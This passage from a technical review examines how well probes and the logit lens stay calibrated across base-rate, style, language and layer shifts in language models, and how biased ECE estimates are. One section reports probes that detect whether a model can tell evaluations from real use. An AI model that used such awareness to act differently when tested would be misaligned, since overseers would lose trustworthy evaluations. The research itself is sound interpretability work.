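The AUROC is the same on the new data because it does not depend on the proportion of positives, but the uncorrected probabilities can be far off. For example, a probe might have an AUROC of 0.95, with scores that form two bell curves of equal width, and be calibrated on balanced classes. When 5% of cases are positive, its outputs average 0.21 and its ECE is 0.16. Only 27% of the cases with an output above 0.5 are positive, compared with 88% on the balanced data.

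Researchers often introduce this error themselves, either by using class weights that balance the two classes or by discarding negatives until the classes are the same size. If 5% of the available cases are positive, both methods add ln 19 = 2.94 to the ideal score. A balanced test set then hides the error, because the probe's probabilities are correct at that set's 50% base rate but not at the base rate in use.

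The correction assumes that the probe was calibrated at the old base rate. If its log-odds were twice as large as they should be, an output of 0.9 meant a probability of 0.75 on balanced data. At a base rate of 5%, the same output means 0.14, but the correction gives 0.32. The slope therefore needs fixing before the correction is applied.

The correction also assumes that only the base rate has changed, which can be badly wrong. For the Qwen probe of Xi and colleagues, the share of correct answers fell from 73.5% in training to 26.7% on EntityQuestions. The formula would subtract 2.03 from every score and turn an output of 0.5 into 0.12. Yet the uncorrected probe was well calibrated on EntityQuestions, with an ECE of 0.014, so the correction would have made its probabilities worse. The hidden states apparently already reflected the model's lower accuracy, so the probe's outputs fell with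 it. Knowing the new base rate is therefore not enough to justify the correction, but a small labelled sample of the new data can show whether cases with an output near 0.5 are still positive about half the time.

### Two topics and one offset

A dataset often contains several populations, and each may need its own offset. Suppose a probe checks statements on two topics, with equal numbers of true and false statements in each. On the first topic, true statements score 2 and false ones score −2. On the second, all scores are 4 higher, so true statements score 6 and false ones score 2. The AUROC is 1 within each topic and 0.875 for the two combined.

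The sigmoid turns a score of 2 into a probability of 0.88, but only half of the statements with that score are true. The ECE over both topics is 0.22. Recalibrating on the combined data changes 0.88 to 0.5 and brings the ECE to 0, but 0.5 is wrong on both topics, because all statements with a score of 2 are true on the first topic and false on the second. Subtracting 4 from every score on the second topic would solve the problem, but this requires knowing each statement's topic.

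Xi and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen3-14B's answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained a new probe on MMLU and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. Across all questions, the probe's ECE was 0.030. On questions where the model's usual answer changed with the order, the probe's average output was 0.573, but only 42% of the answers were correct. A user can find these questions by reordering the options, without knowing the correct answers, and so could correct the probe's outputs on them separately.

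On questions the model got wrong in every order, the probe's average output was 0.674, while accuracy was 4%. This gap is harder to interpret, because any imperfect probe looks overconfident on cases selected for being wrong. But it does show that the probe often misses errors the model makes consistently.

### Why the sigmoid may have the wrong shape

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score. They do if the scores of both classes form bell curves of equal width. With means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the log-odds are

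ln(σ₀ / σ₁) + (s − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) − (s − μ₁)² / (2σ₁²) + logit(π)

The squared terms in s cancel only if σ₁ = σ₀. A class that mixes several populations, such as obvious errors and subtle ones, may well have a wider spread of scores than the other class.

Suppose the classes are balanced and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for negatives, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for positives. The log-odds of a positive label at score s are then −1.19 + 0.5s + 0.375s². The probability of a positive label is lowest at a score of −0.67, where it is 0.20, and rises again for lower scores. Only about 0.4% of cases score below −3, but 82% of those are positive. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot fit a curve that falls and then rises, so both would give these cases low probabilities.

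Heavy tails cause a different error, which is overconfidence at extreme scores. Mixing populations with different spreads can produce heavy tails, meaning more extreme scores than a normal distribution would give. Take two balanced classes whose scores follow Laplace distributions with centres at −1 and 1 and a scale of 1. Between the centres, the log-odds at score s are 2s. Beyond them, the log-odds stay at −2 or 2, so the correct probability never exceeds 0.88. A sigmoid with the correct slope between the centres gives 0.998 at a score of 3. Isotonic regression can fit the correct curve because the curve never falls. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the correct probability returns towards the base rate at extreme scores, and an increasing map fails again.

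A recalibration curve also depends on the proportion of each population in the data used to fit it. If those proportions change, the right curve changes too, even if nothing changes within any population.

### The same medical questions in four styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) kept the base rate fixed and changed the style of the text. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's language, a clinical note and casual internet writing. In the casual register, a question about heart failure became "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol".

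They showed four language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained a logistic regression probe at every second layer on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 questions in all four registers. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Register | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
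|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Casual | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |

Moving from textbook prose to another register lowers the AUROC by 0.095 on average and raises the raw ECE from 0.23 to 0.38. Half of the answers are correct in every register, so a change in base rate cannot explain the rise. But much of the miscalibration was already present on textbook prose. With only 800 training cases for hidden states of 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, overconfidence was likely even without a change of register.

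The new styles also appear to shift the offset, and not always in the same direction. On clinical notes, with a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy and F1 score of the Gemma-3-4B probe imply that it classified 15 of the 200 answers as correct. The Qwen2.5-7B probe classified 158 as correct, when 100 were. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. Some of this variation may have other causes, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each style, and each threshold is based on only 200 cases.

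The paper tests recalibration on 100 cases per model and register, after fitting the corrections on another 100. With so few test cases, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.08 if its outputs filled four bins. The textbook probes may therefore be nearly calibrated after Platt scaling. The results for the other registers are harder to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the corrections were fitted on textbook cases or on cases from the same register. If they were fitted on textbook cases, the remaining error shows that a correction fitted to one style works less well on another. If they were fitted on the same register, noise could explain much of the error, particularly for isotonic regression, which overfits small samples more easily.

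Training on seven medical specialties and testing on eight others lowered the AUROC by only 0.031, but the average AUROC ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. A weaker signal needs a gentler slope, so a slope that suits nephrology is probably too steep for rheumatology. The study did not report calibration by specialty.

Some of the ranking that survived a change of style may rest on answer length. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than incorrect ones, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text. Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original exam answers, where word count gave only 0.52 and the probes averaged 0.653. They also tested the textbook probes on 84 questions that the public had posted online, paired with claims of nearly equal length. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only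 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller models.

### From trivia to mathematics, and from French to Spanish

Xi and colleagues also applied their TriviaQA probe, without retraining or recalibration, to Qwen3-14B's answers to MATH-500. The AUROC was still 0.864, but the ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.015 on TriviaQA. The confidence that the model wrote next to its answers ranked them less well but was better calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.638 and an ECE of 0.045. That ECE is low mainly because the model was confident almost everywhere and 94.4% of the answers were correct. The AUROC and ECE for the written confidence cover only the 70% of answers that came with a readable confidence score.

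Xi and colleagues attribute the probe's high ECE to the change in accuracy, from about 73% to 94%, but this can explain only part of it. If the probe had scored correct and incorrect answers as before, the change in accuracy could have raised the ECE by at most its own size, about 0.21. The probe's average output would also have risen, because correct answers score higher and there were more of them.

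Only 5.6% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.056 of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The average output was therefore between 0.55 and 0.66, lower than on TriviaQA even though the model was right more often. The mathematical text must have lowered the scores of many correct answers. The base-rate formula would have raised the probabilities, but not by enough.

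A smaller change in the data can have a similar effect. When the probe trained on MMLU was applied to answers from MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options instead of four, its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.828, but its ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089. Accuracy fell by three percentage points, which explains at most about half of the increase in ECE.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answers to French questions were correct, then tested it on other languages. The probe applies a linear classifier to a learned weighted average of the hidden states from all layers. Its ranking of answers worsened fairly steadily as the language became less similar to French, while its calibration changed less predictably. They suggest that calibration depends mainly on how the model's accuracy differs between languages.

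One result from the same study doesn't fit this explanation. On MKQA, a set of translated factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered 18% of the questions correctly in both French and Spanish. The probe that read the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.82 in both languages, but its ECE rose from 0.12 in French to 0.20 in Spanish. Since accuracy and AUROC were the same, something about the Spanish hidden states must have changed the scores.

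### When more training labels make calibration worse

More labels from the original source can improve or worsen calibration on the new one. In PRISM, Koyun also tested the pathology probes on tiles from sources other than the one they were trained on. In four pairs of datasets, the label changed along with the images, for example from polyp type to the presence of a tumour. Another twenty pairs came from Camelyon17, which contains tissue from five hospitals. In these pairs, the label was always tumour or normal tissue, and half of each hospital's tiles showed tumour.

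With eight image models, this gave 192 combinations of model and pair. For each one, Koyun measured how the ECE on the target changed as the share of source labels rose from 1% to 100%:

| AUROC on the target | Combinations in which more source labels raised the ECE |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 88% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 88% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 86% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 8% |
| Above 0.95 | 1% |

The training recipe probably explains this, though Koyun did not test it. With C fixed, adding labels weakens the penalty and usually makes the outputs more extreme. This corrects the underconfidence that most of these probes had if the ranking transfers, but if the ranking is no better than chance, it only makes the guesses more confident. With balanced classes, the ECE of a probe that ranks at chance is the average distance of its outputs from 0.5. The GigaPath probe trained on all the polyp labels had an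 AUROC of 0.487 on tumours. Its ECE was 0.462, close to the maximum of 0.5, compared with 0.243 when trained on 1% of the labels.

Similarly, temperature scaling on source data worsened the target ECE in 61% of the cases where the label changed and in 16% of the cases where only the hospital changed. If a probe is underconfident, this scaling makes its outputs more extreme, which again helps only if the ranking transfers.

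The AUROC boundary of 0.85 is specific to these experiments. Low AUROCs occurred mostly where the label had changed, so the effect of poor ranking is hard to separate from that of a new label. The association holds within Camelyon17, where the correlation between target AUROC and the change in ECE was −0.65. But all eight Camelyon17 combinations below 0.85 involve CLIP, the only model trained on general images. For the other seven models, more labels raised the ECE in only 2 of 140 combinations.

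If ECE on the target rises as more source labels are added, Koyun suggests treating the rise as a sign that the probe does not transfer. But measuring that ECE requires target labels, and the same labels could be used to compute the AUROC directly.

Even where transfer succeeds, new data affects the probabilities more than the ranking. With all labels, the average AUROC varied little between target hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The raw ECE varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.043 between target hospitals and 0.020 between source hospitals, so calibration depended more on where a probe was used than on where it was trained.

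### When the ranking fails or reverses

The medical probes ranked answers much worse on other exams. Without retraining, their AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21, to 0.56, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. To test whether question format was responsible, Mishra and colleagues had Sonnet rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.56. By elimination, they suspect the cause is the way MedMCQA's incorrect answers are written.

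At an AUROC of 0.56, recalibration can make the probabilities calibrated but not informative, because nearly all of them would have to be close to the base rate. Individual errors can also be extreme. For one question about p-values, the Llama-3-8B probe output 1.000 for the incorrect answer and 0.003 for the correct one. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still in the wrong order.

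An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking has reversed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether hidden states distinguish tests from ordinary use. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair referred to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used this direction to separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models, but at several other layers it was below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that.

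A layer can still hold the information when its ranking reverses, since changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Platt scaling on labels from the new data would make this change by fitting a negative slope. Temperature scaling with a positive temperature cannot reverse the ranking, and isotonic regression would at best give nearly every case the base rate. Without new labels, a reversal is worse than a ranking at chance, because the cases with the highest outputs are the least likely to be positive.

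Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length, so the reversals may not concern evaluation awareness itself. The 16 pairs controlled for these differences only in setting the direction. The results also depend on which tokens are scored. When the researchers averaged the probe's scores over all tokens of a prompt instead of using only the last one, the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B also separated the two kinds of prompt.

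### Whether one layer transfers best on both measures

None of these studies shows that ranking and probabilities transfer best at different layers. Xi and colleagues measured both at every layer on three unfamiliar datasets and found that both were best at roughly the same layers, although the large changes in base rate in their data may have contributed to this.

In the medical study, the choice of layer mattered even for ranking alone. When Mishra and colleagues chose one layer per model using only textbook cases, AUROC fell by an average of 0.160 in the other registers, compared with 0.080 when they chose it by the average over all four registers. The best layer for the training data was therefore often not the best for new styles. They did not report how calibration varied across layers.

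The closest evidence of a split between ranking and calibration comes from comparing token positions. In their cross-lingual experiments, Kyriakou and colleagues got better ranking from the last token of the answer but lower calibration error from the last token of the question. On Polish MKQA questions, the AUROC was 0.73 and the ECE 0.24 at the end of the answer, compared with 0.67 and 0.13 at the end of the question. Their probe pools all layers, so this result does not show how depth affects either measure. A weaker probe may also have a lower ECE because its outputs stay closer to the base rate.

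Similarly, the layer that ranks new data best may plausibly not be the best calibrated. Ranking depends on whether the probe's direction still separates the classes, while calibration also depends on how far the new data shift all scores along that direction. If a layer represents the style of a text strongly and the probe's direction overlaps with that representation, a change of style will shift every score at that layer but largely preserve the order within the new style. Another layer might separate the classes slightly less well, but its offset might still fit the new data. To test this, researchers could train a probe at every layer on one source, measure AUROC and ECE on another, and then refit only the offset on the second source to see how much of the calibration error disappears.

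## How the model's own confidence changes from layer to layer

All the probes discussed so far were trained on labelled cases. A language model's own confidence is the probability it gives to the next token, and researchers can compute a version of it at every layer without training anything. In phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, this confidence is far too high at late layers that are already about as accurate as the final layer. Most of the excess disappears just before the output.

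### Reading a hidden state through the output matrix

The method, known as the logit lens, dates from 2020. A model turns its final hidden state into next-token probabilities in three steps, and the logit lens applies the same steps to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

1. The final normalisation, often LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the numbers in h, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift.
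2. The output matrix W, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, turns the result into one score per token: z = W × LN(h).
3. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

If we consider only the answers YES and NO, the probability of YES is sigmoid(z_YES − z_NO), where z is an answer's logit. The logit lens is then a linear probe on the normalised hidden state, with weights w_YES − w_NO. The model learned these weights for its final layer, and the lens uses them unchanged at every layer. A trained probe learns a separate direction, slope and offset at each layer, so its slope can be gentler where that fits the hidden states better.

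Activation size may explain some of the differences between trained probes, but it cannot affect the logit lens, which normalises the hidden state h before applying the output matrix. Multiplying h by ten leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The lens's confidence depends on how much of h's length lies in directions to which the output matrix responds.

Middle layers may also store information in a different format from the one the output matrix was trained on, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the critical limitation of the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favours certain tokens until almost the last layer. The tuned lens avoids much of this bias by first passing the hidden state through a linear map and an offset, trained separately for each layer to reproduce the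 model's final output. In BLOOM 560M, it predicted text substantially better than the logit lens. Some of the calibration error at a middle layer may therefore come from the readout.

The result also depends on which tokens the confidence calculation includes. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which examines fake-news detection, notes that in middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. It computed confidence over the whole vocabulary and over only the two answer letters. For the large effects, the two versions of ECE differed by at most about 0.05.

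A layer's confidence can be measured for its own top answer or for the final layer's answer, and the resulting curves are not comparable. The first method compares each layer's confidence in its top answer with the accuracy of that answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) instead takes the final layer's answer and records the probability that each earlier layer gives it. Suppose a middle layer gives 0.96 to option A and 0.01 to option C, and the final layer correctly chooses C. The middle layer is overconfident by the first method, because A is wrong, but underconfident by the second, because it gave the correct answer only 0.01.

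### Phi-2 is overconfident until the last layer

Joshi and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy for each layer's top answer in phi-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used the four-option questions of MMLU and took each layer's answer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names a letter.

For phi-2, whose layers run from 0 to 31, accuracy on the humanities questions stays near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22 and levels off around layer 26. ECE rises over layers 25 to 28 and then falls to 0.0345 at layer 31. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a "confidence correction phase". Another of their plots gives a final ECE of 0.0846 for the same model and subject group, with a slightly different accuracy, and they do not explain the difference.

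They give exact values for the science and mathematics questions:

| Layer | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.214 | 0.917 | 0.703 |
| 22 | 0.215 | 0.963 | 0.748 |
| 24 | 0.398 | 0.744 | 0.346 |
| 26 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 0.289 |
| 28 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 0.330 |
| 30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 0.224 |
| 31 | 0.446 | 0.504 | 0.059 |

In every row the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, apart from rounding, so all of the error is overconfidence. The rise in ECE between layers 26 and 28 is small compared with the ECE at layers 20 to 22. About 60% of the fall after layer 28 happens in the last layer, where mean confidence drops from 0.676 to 0.504 and accuracy barely changes.

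At layers 20 to 22, accuracy stays at 21% while confidence exceeds 0.9. This pattern suggests a different kind of error from the one at later layers. The readout may be giving the same letter for nearly every question because of an offset in favour of that letter. If so, a gentler slope would lower the confidence without improving the answers.

The other three models show a similar rise and fall on MMLU. The gap between the layer where accuracy levels off and the layer where ECE starts its late rise is clearest in Llama-3-8B, at layers 17 and 25. On four other datasets, which test grammar, cause and effect, sentiment and common misconceptions, accuracy either kept rising through the late layers or never got far above chance, so Joshi and colleagues could not isolate a correction phase as clearly. The final layer is also not always well calibrated. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, the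 misconceptions dataset, Llama-3-8B ends with an accuracy of 0.486 and an ECE of 0.303.

These curves show accuracy, not AUROC. Even if every answer stayed the same between layers 28 and 31, the model's confidence could become better or worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can improve while accuracy stays flat, but it doesn't show whether separability, in the sense used for probes, also stays flat.

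### Pushing hidden states along a calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that accounts for the correction. They measured how each of phi-2's last three layers changed the hidden state, scaled each change to a length of 1, and averaged the three. (An appendix instead describes the direction as the result of linear probes aligned with calibration error.) Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states of late layers lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. They computed the direction from humanities questions, but it also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. Similar directions in the other three models brought no consistent improvement.

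The vector is the average change that phi-2's last layers make to the hidden state. Adding it earlier may just make part of that change in advance, which would lower ECE whether or not the direction has a special role in calibration. The paper reports no comparison with a random vector of the same length. That comparison matters because the readouts were overconfident, and an added vector can lower confidence merely by making the hidden state longer, since the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in it.

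### Neurons that lower confidence through the normalisation

Some neurons in language models appear to work this way. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP, and when active it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied final-layer neurons that add unusually long vectors but have little direct effect on the token scores. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier named them entropy neurons because they affect entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens.

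GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns the 768 numbers of the hidden state into 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions in the hidden state barely affect those scores. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of entropy neurons lies almost entirely in these directions. It therefore has little direct effect on the scores, but it still adds to the length of the hidden state.

Suppose the part of a hidden state that the output matrix turns into token scores has a length of 10, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at a right angle to it. The total length doubles to √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. Normalisation then scales the whole vector back to a standard length, which halves the original part and the differences between token scores compared with their values without the neuron. If two tokens had scores 4 apart, the difference falls to 2, and the preferred token's probability relative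 to the other falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the tokens doesn't change, and the effect is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's scaling factor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two changes were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the scaling factor was fixed, so most of their effect passes through the normalisation. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

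The effect can be large when a text repeats itself and the next token is easy to predict. On sequences in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice, keeping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repeat cut the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

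Entropy neurons rarely change the model's answers, but they could improve or worsen how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. AUROC can change even when the tokens in each case stay in the same order, because it compares confidence across cases. An entropy neuron's activation differs from case to case, so each case in effect gets its own temperature. If two answers have confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 and the neuron is active only for the first, their order can reverse.

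*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. This confirms that the neurons mainly affect confidence, but the effect is far smaller than on repeated text. The paper also examines versions of the model trained without LayerNorm, which the neurons rely on to affect the output. It concludes that disabling the neurons does not fully explain why those versions are overconfident.

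Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties, but it searched only among the neurons with the longest output vectors. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, unlike GPT-2, entropy neurons have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a search by length may miss them in some models.

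We don't know whether entropy neurons cause phi-2's late correction. A contribution is plausible because they act in the last layer, where most of the correction on science and mathematics questions takes place. Joshi and colleagues removed the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of directions from phi-2's output matrix and found that accuracy stayed about the same while ECE rose or fell slightly. But this barely tests entropy neurons. The normalisation comes before the output matrix and still uses the full hidden state, so the neurons would lower confidence as before. A better test would be to set the neurons themselves to their average activation, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and then repeat the layer curves.

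### Self-ratings are best in the last layers

A model can also rate its own answer. EAGLE, a method introduced in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025), uses a second prompt to have the model rate how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 9. EAGLE applies the output matrix to the hidden states of the last several layers at the position where the model would write the digit, then averages the resulting scores across those layers. A softmax over the ten digits converts the averaged scores into a probability for each rating, and the confidence is the average rating weighted by these probabilities.

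On GSM8K, Xiao and colleagues tried every range of layers in Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and both ECE and AUROC were best when the range covered only the final few layers. The ECE result agrees with the MMLU curves on calibration, and AUROC adds a measure of ranking, which those curves lack. Trained probes for answer correctness did best earlier, at around 60–65% of the depth. The task may explain the difference, because a self-rating is useful only once the hidden state makes some digits more likely than others. A middle layer may already contain information about correctness without yet making 8 more likely than 3.

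Averaging scores over layers improves calibration considerably in some cases. For Llama3 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.279 when taking the most likely digit from the last layer and 0.188 when taking the average digit from that layer. Averaging the scores over several layers before taking the average digit lowered the ECE to 0.017. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to a richer signal. Alternatively, earlier layers may distinguish less sharply between the digits, so including them would soften the distribution much as a higher temperature would. They report only ECE for this comparison, which isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

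Averaging probabilities instead of scores gave ECEs between 0.58 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.635 for Llama3 8B and 0.641 for Qwen2.5 7B, nearly as high as the models' accuracies of about 0.71 and 0.68 in a related test. Confidences close to 0 would produce this pattern. They would arise if the softmax covered the whole vocabulary and the earlier layers gave almost no probability to any digit.

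ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. On MMLU, EAGLE gave Llama3 8B an ECE of 0.004 but an AUROC of 0.551, barely better than chance.

### One misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a case with the opposite problem. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

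The model's final-layer margin, z_YES − z_NO, still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But the margin was positive in all 1,200 cases, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above 0, so the model always chose YES. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold for the margin on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy to 81.0%. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled cases, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

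If the margins of both classes form bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy at an AUROC of 0.887 is about 80%. The one-number correction therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy that the margin's ranking allows. A logistic regression probe at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8% on structures outside its training data. Correcting the offset accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's, and a better direction or layer accounts for the other 9.

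The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Adding four worked examples moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above 0 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Villuri and colleagues also tested five models in 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and answer order, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording worked only partly for another.

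An offset cannot fix every failure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an AUROC of only 0.03 under one ordering, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving the threshold left accuracy near 50%. On a task that involved following directions through a grid for four to six steps, the small model's margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little information for either readout to recover.

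The task is artificial, and the probe did not rely on logic alone. A probe given the conclusions without their premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, partly because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the offset largely disappears, and the margins have AUROCs of about 0.98. Villuri and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC but not ECE, so their results show that one number can correct the model's decisions but not whether it also yields calibrated probabilities.

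### What the logit lens can predict about a trained probe

A layer that looks badly calibrated through the logit lens may still support a well-calibrated probe. A probe trained on labelled cases can correct the lens's slope or offset. It can also learn a different direction if the lens uses the wrong one, as the lens may at layers that store information in another format. *LLM Microscope* (2025) offers some evidence that internal layers help rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct from features of the logit lens and the tuned lens, such as entropy. Classifiers that used internal layers had higher AUROCs than those that used only the final layer, although the final layer's entropy was among the most important features.

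Even if the last layer is well calibrated when read through the lens, a probe may be better calibrated on an earlier layer. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained linear probes on the layers of image classifiers and found that calibration was best in the middle layers and got worse towards the output. Joshi and colleagues contrast their own curves with these results. The two studies used different networks as well as different methods, so the comparison cannot show which explains the difference.

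The two methods also measure different things. The lens measures confidence in whichever answer scores highest at a given layer, and this answer can change with depth. In phi-2, the share of correct answers on science and mathematics questions rises from 21% at layer 20 to 45% at layer 31, so the base rate for the lens differs from layer to layer. A probe trained to predict whether the model's final answer is correct has the same labels at every layer. Its calibration curve could be flat where the lens shows a steep fall.

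A probe trained on the final layer can also use directions that the output matrix nearly ignores. An entropy neuron's activation can affect the model's output only by scaling all token scores together. A linear probe can give that activation its own weight, which would help the probe rank answers if the neuron tends to be more active when the model is about to make a mistake.

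## Choosing a layer and recalibrating its scores

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 40 layers and plots each probe's ECE. Some of the differences between layers are measurement error, and others would disappear if the researcher refitted each probe's slope and offset on a few hundred labelled cases. A good choice of layer depends on the differences that remain after accounting for both.

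### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated probe

If a perfectly calibrated probe has outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is tested on 200 cases with 15 bins, each bin holds about 13 cases. In the bin around 0.5, six or seven of them should be positive, but a count two higher or lower is common. ECE adds up the absolute differences, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The average ECE in this example is about 0.09, although the true calibration error is 0.

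For any calibrated probe, the average ECE from chance alone is roughly

0.8 × Σ_k (n_k / n) × √( p_k (1 − p_k) / n_k )

where p_k is the mean output in bin k. With evenly spread outputs this comes to 0.31 × √(number of bins / n), so it takes about 15,000 test cases to get a 15-bin ECE down to 0.01. Other patterns of outputs give other values:

| Outputs of a perfectly calibrated probe | Average ECE, 200 cases | Average ECE, 2,000 cases |
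|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| All close to 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Half at 0.02, half at 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

If these were probes at three layers, a plot based on 200 cases would rank the moderately informative layer last, behind a layer with no information about the label. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes more generally that the usual estimate is too high by an amount that can differ between models.

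Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidence scores of real image classifiers, generated artificial test sets with a known true error, and compared the estimates with that error. With 200 cases and 15 bins, the estimate was systematically too high for a perfectly calibrated model, even though its confidences were bunched near 1. They used squared differences, which give bins with few cases more influence than the ordinary ECE does.

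Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the estimate of calibration error noisier. With fewer bins, real errors can cancel. For example, if half of the outputs in a bin are 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low, the bin shows no error. With unlimited data, binning can only lower the estimated error, but Roelofs and colleagues found that the estimate could be too high or too low with a finite test set. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set.

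Many probes for easy labels give outputs crowded near 0 and 1, so bins of equal width put almost all cases into the two outermost bins. With 15 bins, the lowest covers outputs from 0 to 0.067, so it cannot distinguish a probe that correctly outputs 0.001 for some cases and 0.05 for others from one that outputs 0.02 for all of them. Bins with equal numbers of cases divide the crowded regions more finely. In the simulations, they gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width for every binned method.

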